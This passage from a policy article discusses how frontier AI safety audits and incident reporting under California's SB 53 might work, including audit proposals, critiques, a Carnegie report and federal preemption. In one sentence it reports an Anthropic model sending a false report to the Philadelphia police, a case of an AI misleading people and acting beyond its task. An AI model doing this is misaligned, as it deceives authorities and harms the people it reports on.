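The audit proposals differ in ways that could matter as much as whether audits happen. Under Google's proposal, auditors would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process. As with SB 53, a company that promised little could pass easily. Anthropic's proposal to assign auditors at random would stop companies from picking a lenient one, which hospitals and ISO-certified factories can do. The strongest version would combine random assignment with a standard that the company had not written. But until a good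 standard for catastrophic risk exists, strict auditors could push companies toward passing the wrong tests.

### Are the companies writing their own rules?

Critics of these proposals include smaller competitors such as Cohere, advocacy groups and some governments. Their suspicion is understandable, because companies wrote the frameworks, lawmakers made them compulsory, and the same companies are now proposing how auditors should check them. Pielemeier and colleagues think the proposals still don't make clear who would be responsible and liable when something goes wrong.

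The defense is that lawmakers have few alternatives. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a dilemma for governments. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by trusting companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and having public bodies verify what they say. The disclosures are supposed to provide evidence for better laws later.

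The argument from expertise is strong on technical questions, such as how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, but much weaker on who should know about an accident. For example, OpenAI proposed changing SB 53 to define a serious incident as conduct that could get past an outsider's security controls and expose confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover another incident in the advocacy groups' complaint, in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, because that required no break-in. Deciding whether the public should hear about such a case takes no special knowledge of AI.

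People who work on these rules also move between the two sides. Two contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined frontier AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of the writing group, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, went to OpenAI. The report discloses both moves and says that the two worked on it before they moved. Few people understand the subject well, so some movement is unavoidable, but it gives governments another reason to build their own expertise.

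Verification has lagged. Ziosi and colleagues say California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They leave open how detailed a framework should be. If a state required more detail, companies would benefit less from vague wording, because they could no longer avoid a specific promise by leaving the subject out.

Congress could make the present arrangement harder to correct by overriding state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have applied the three states' approach nationwide. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Such a law could have stopped California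 from extending SB 53 to models in testing, just after the hack had shown the need for that change. By early December, none of the three serious proposals in Congress would have overridden stronger state laws, so California could still make the change.
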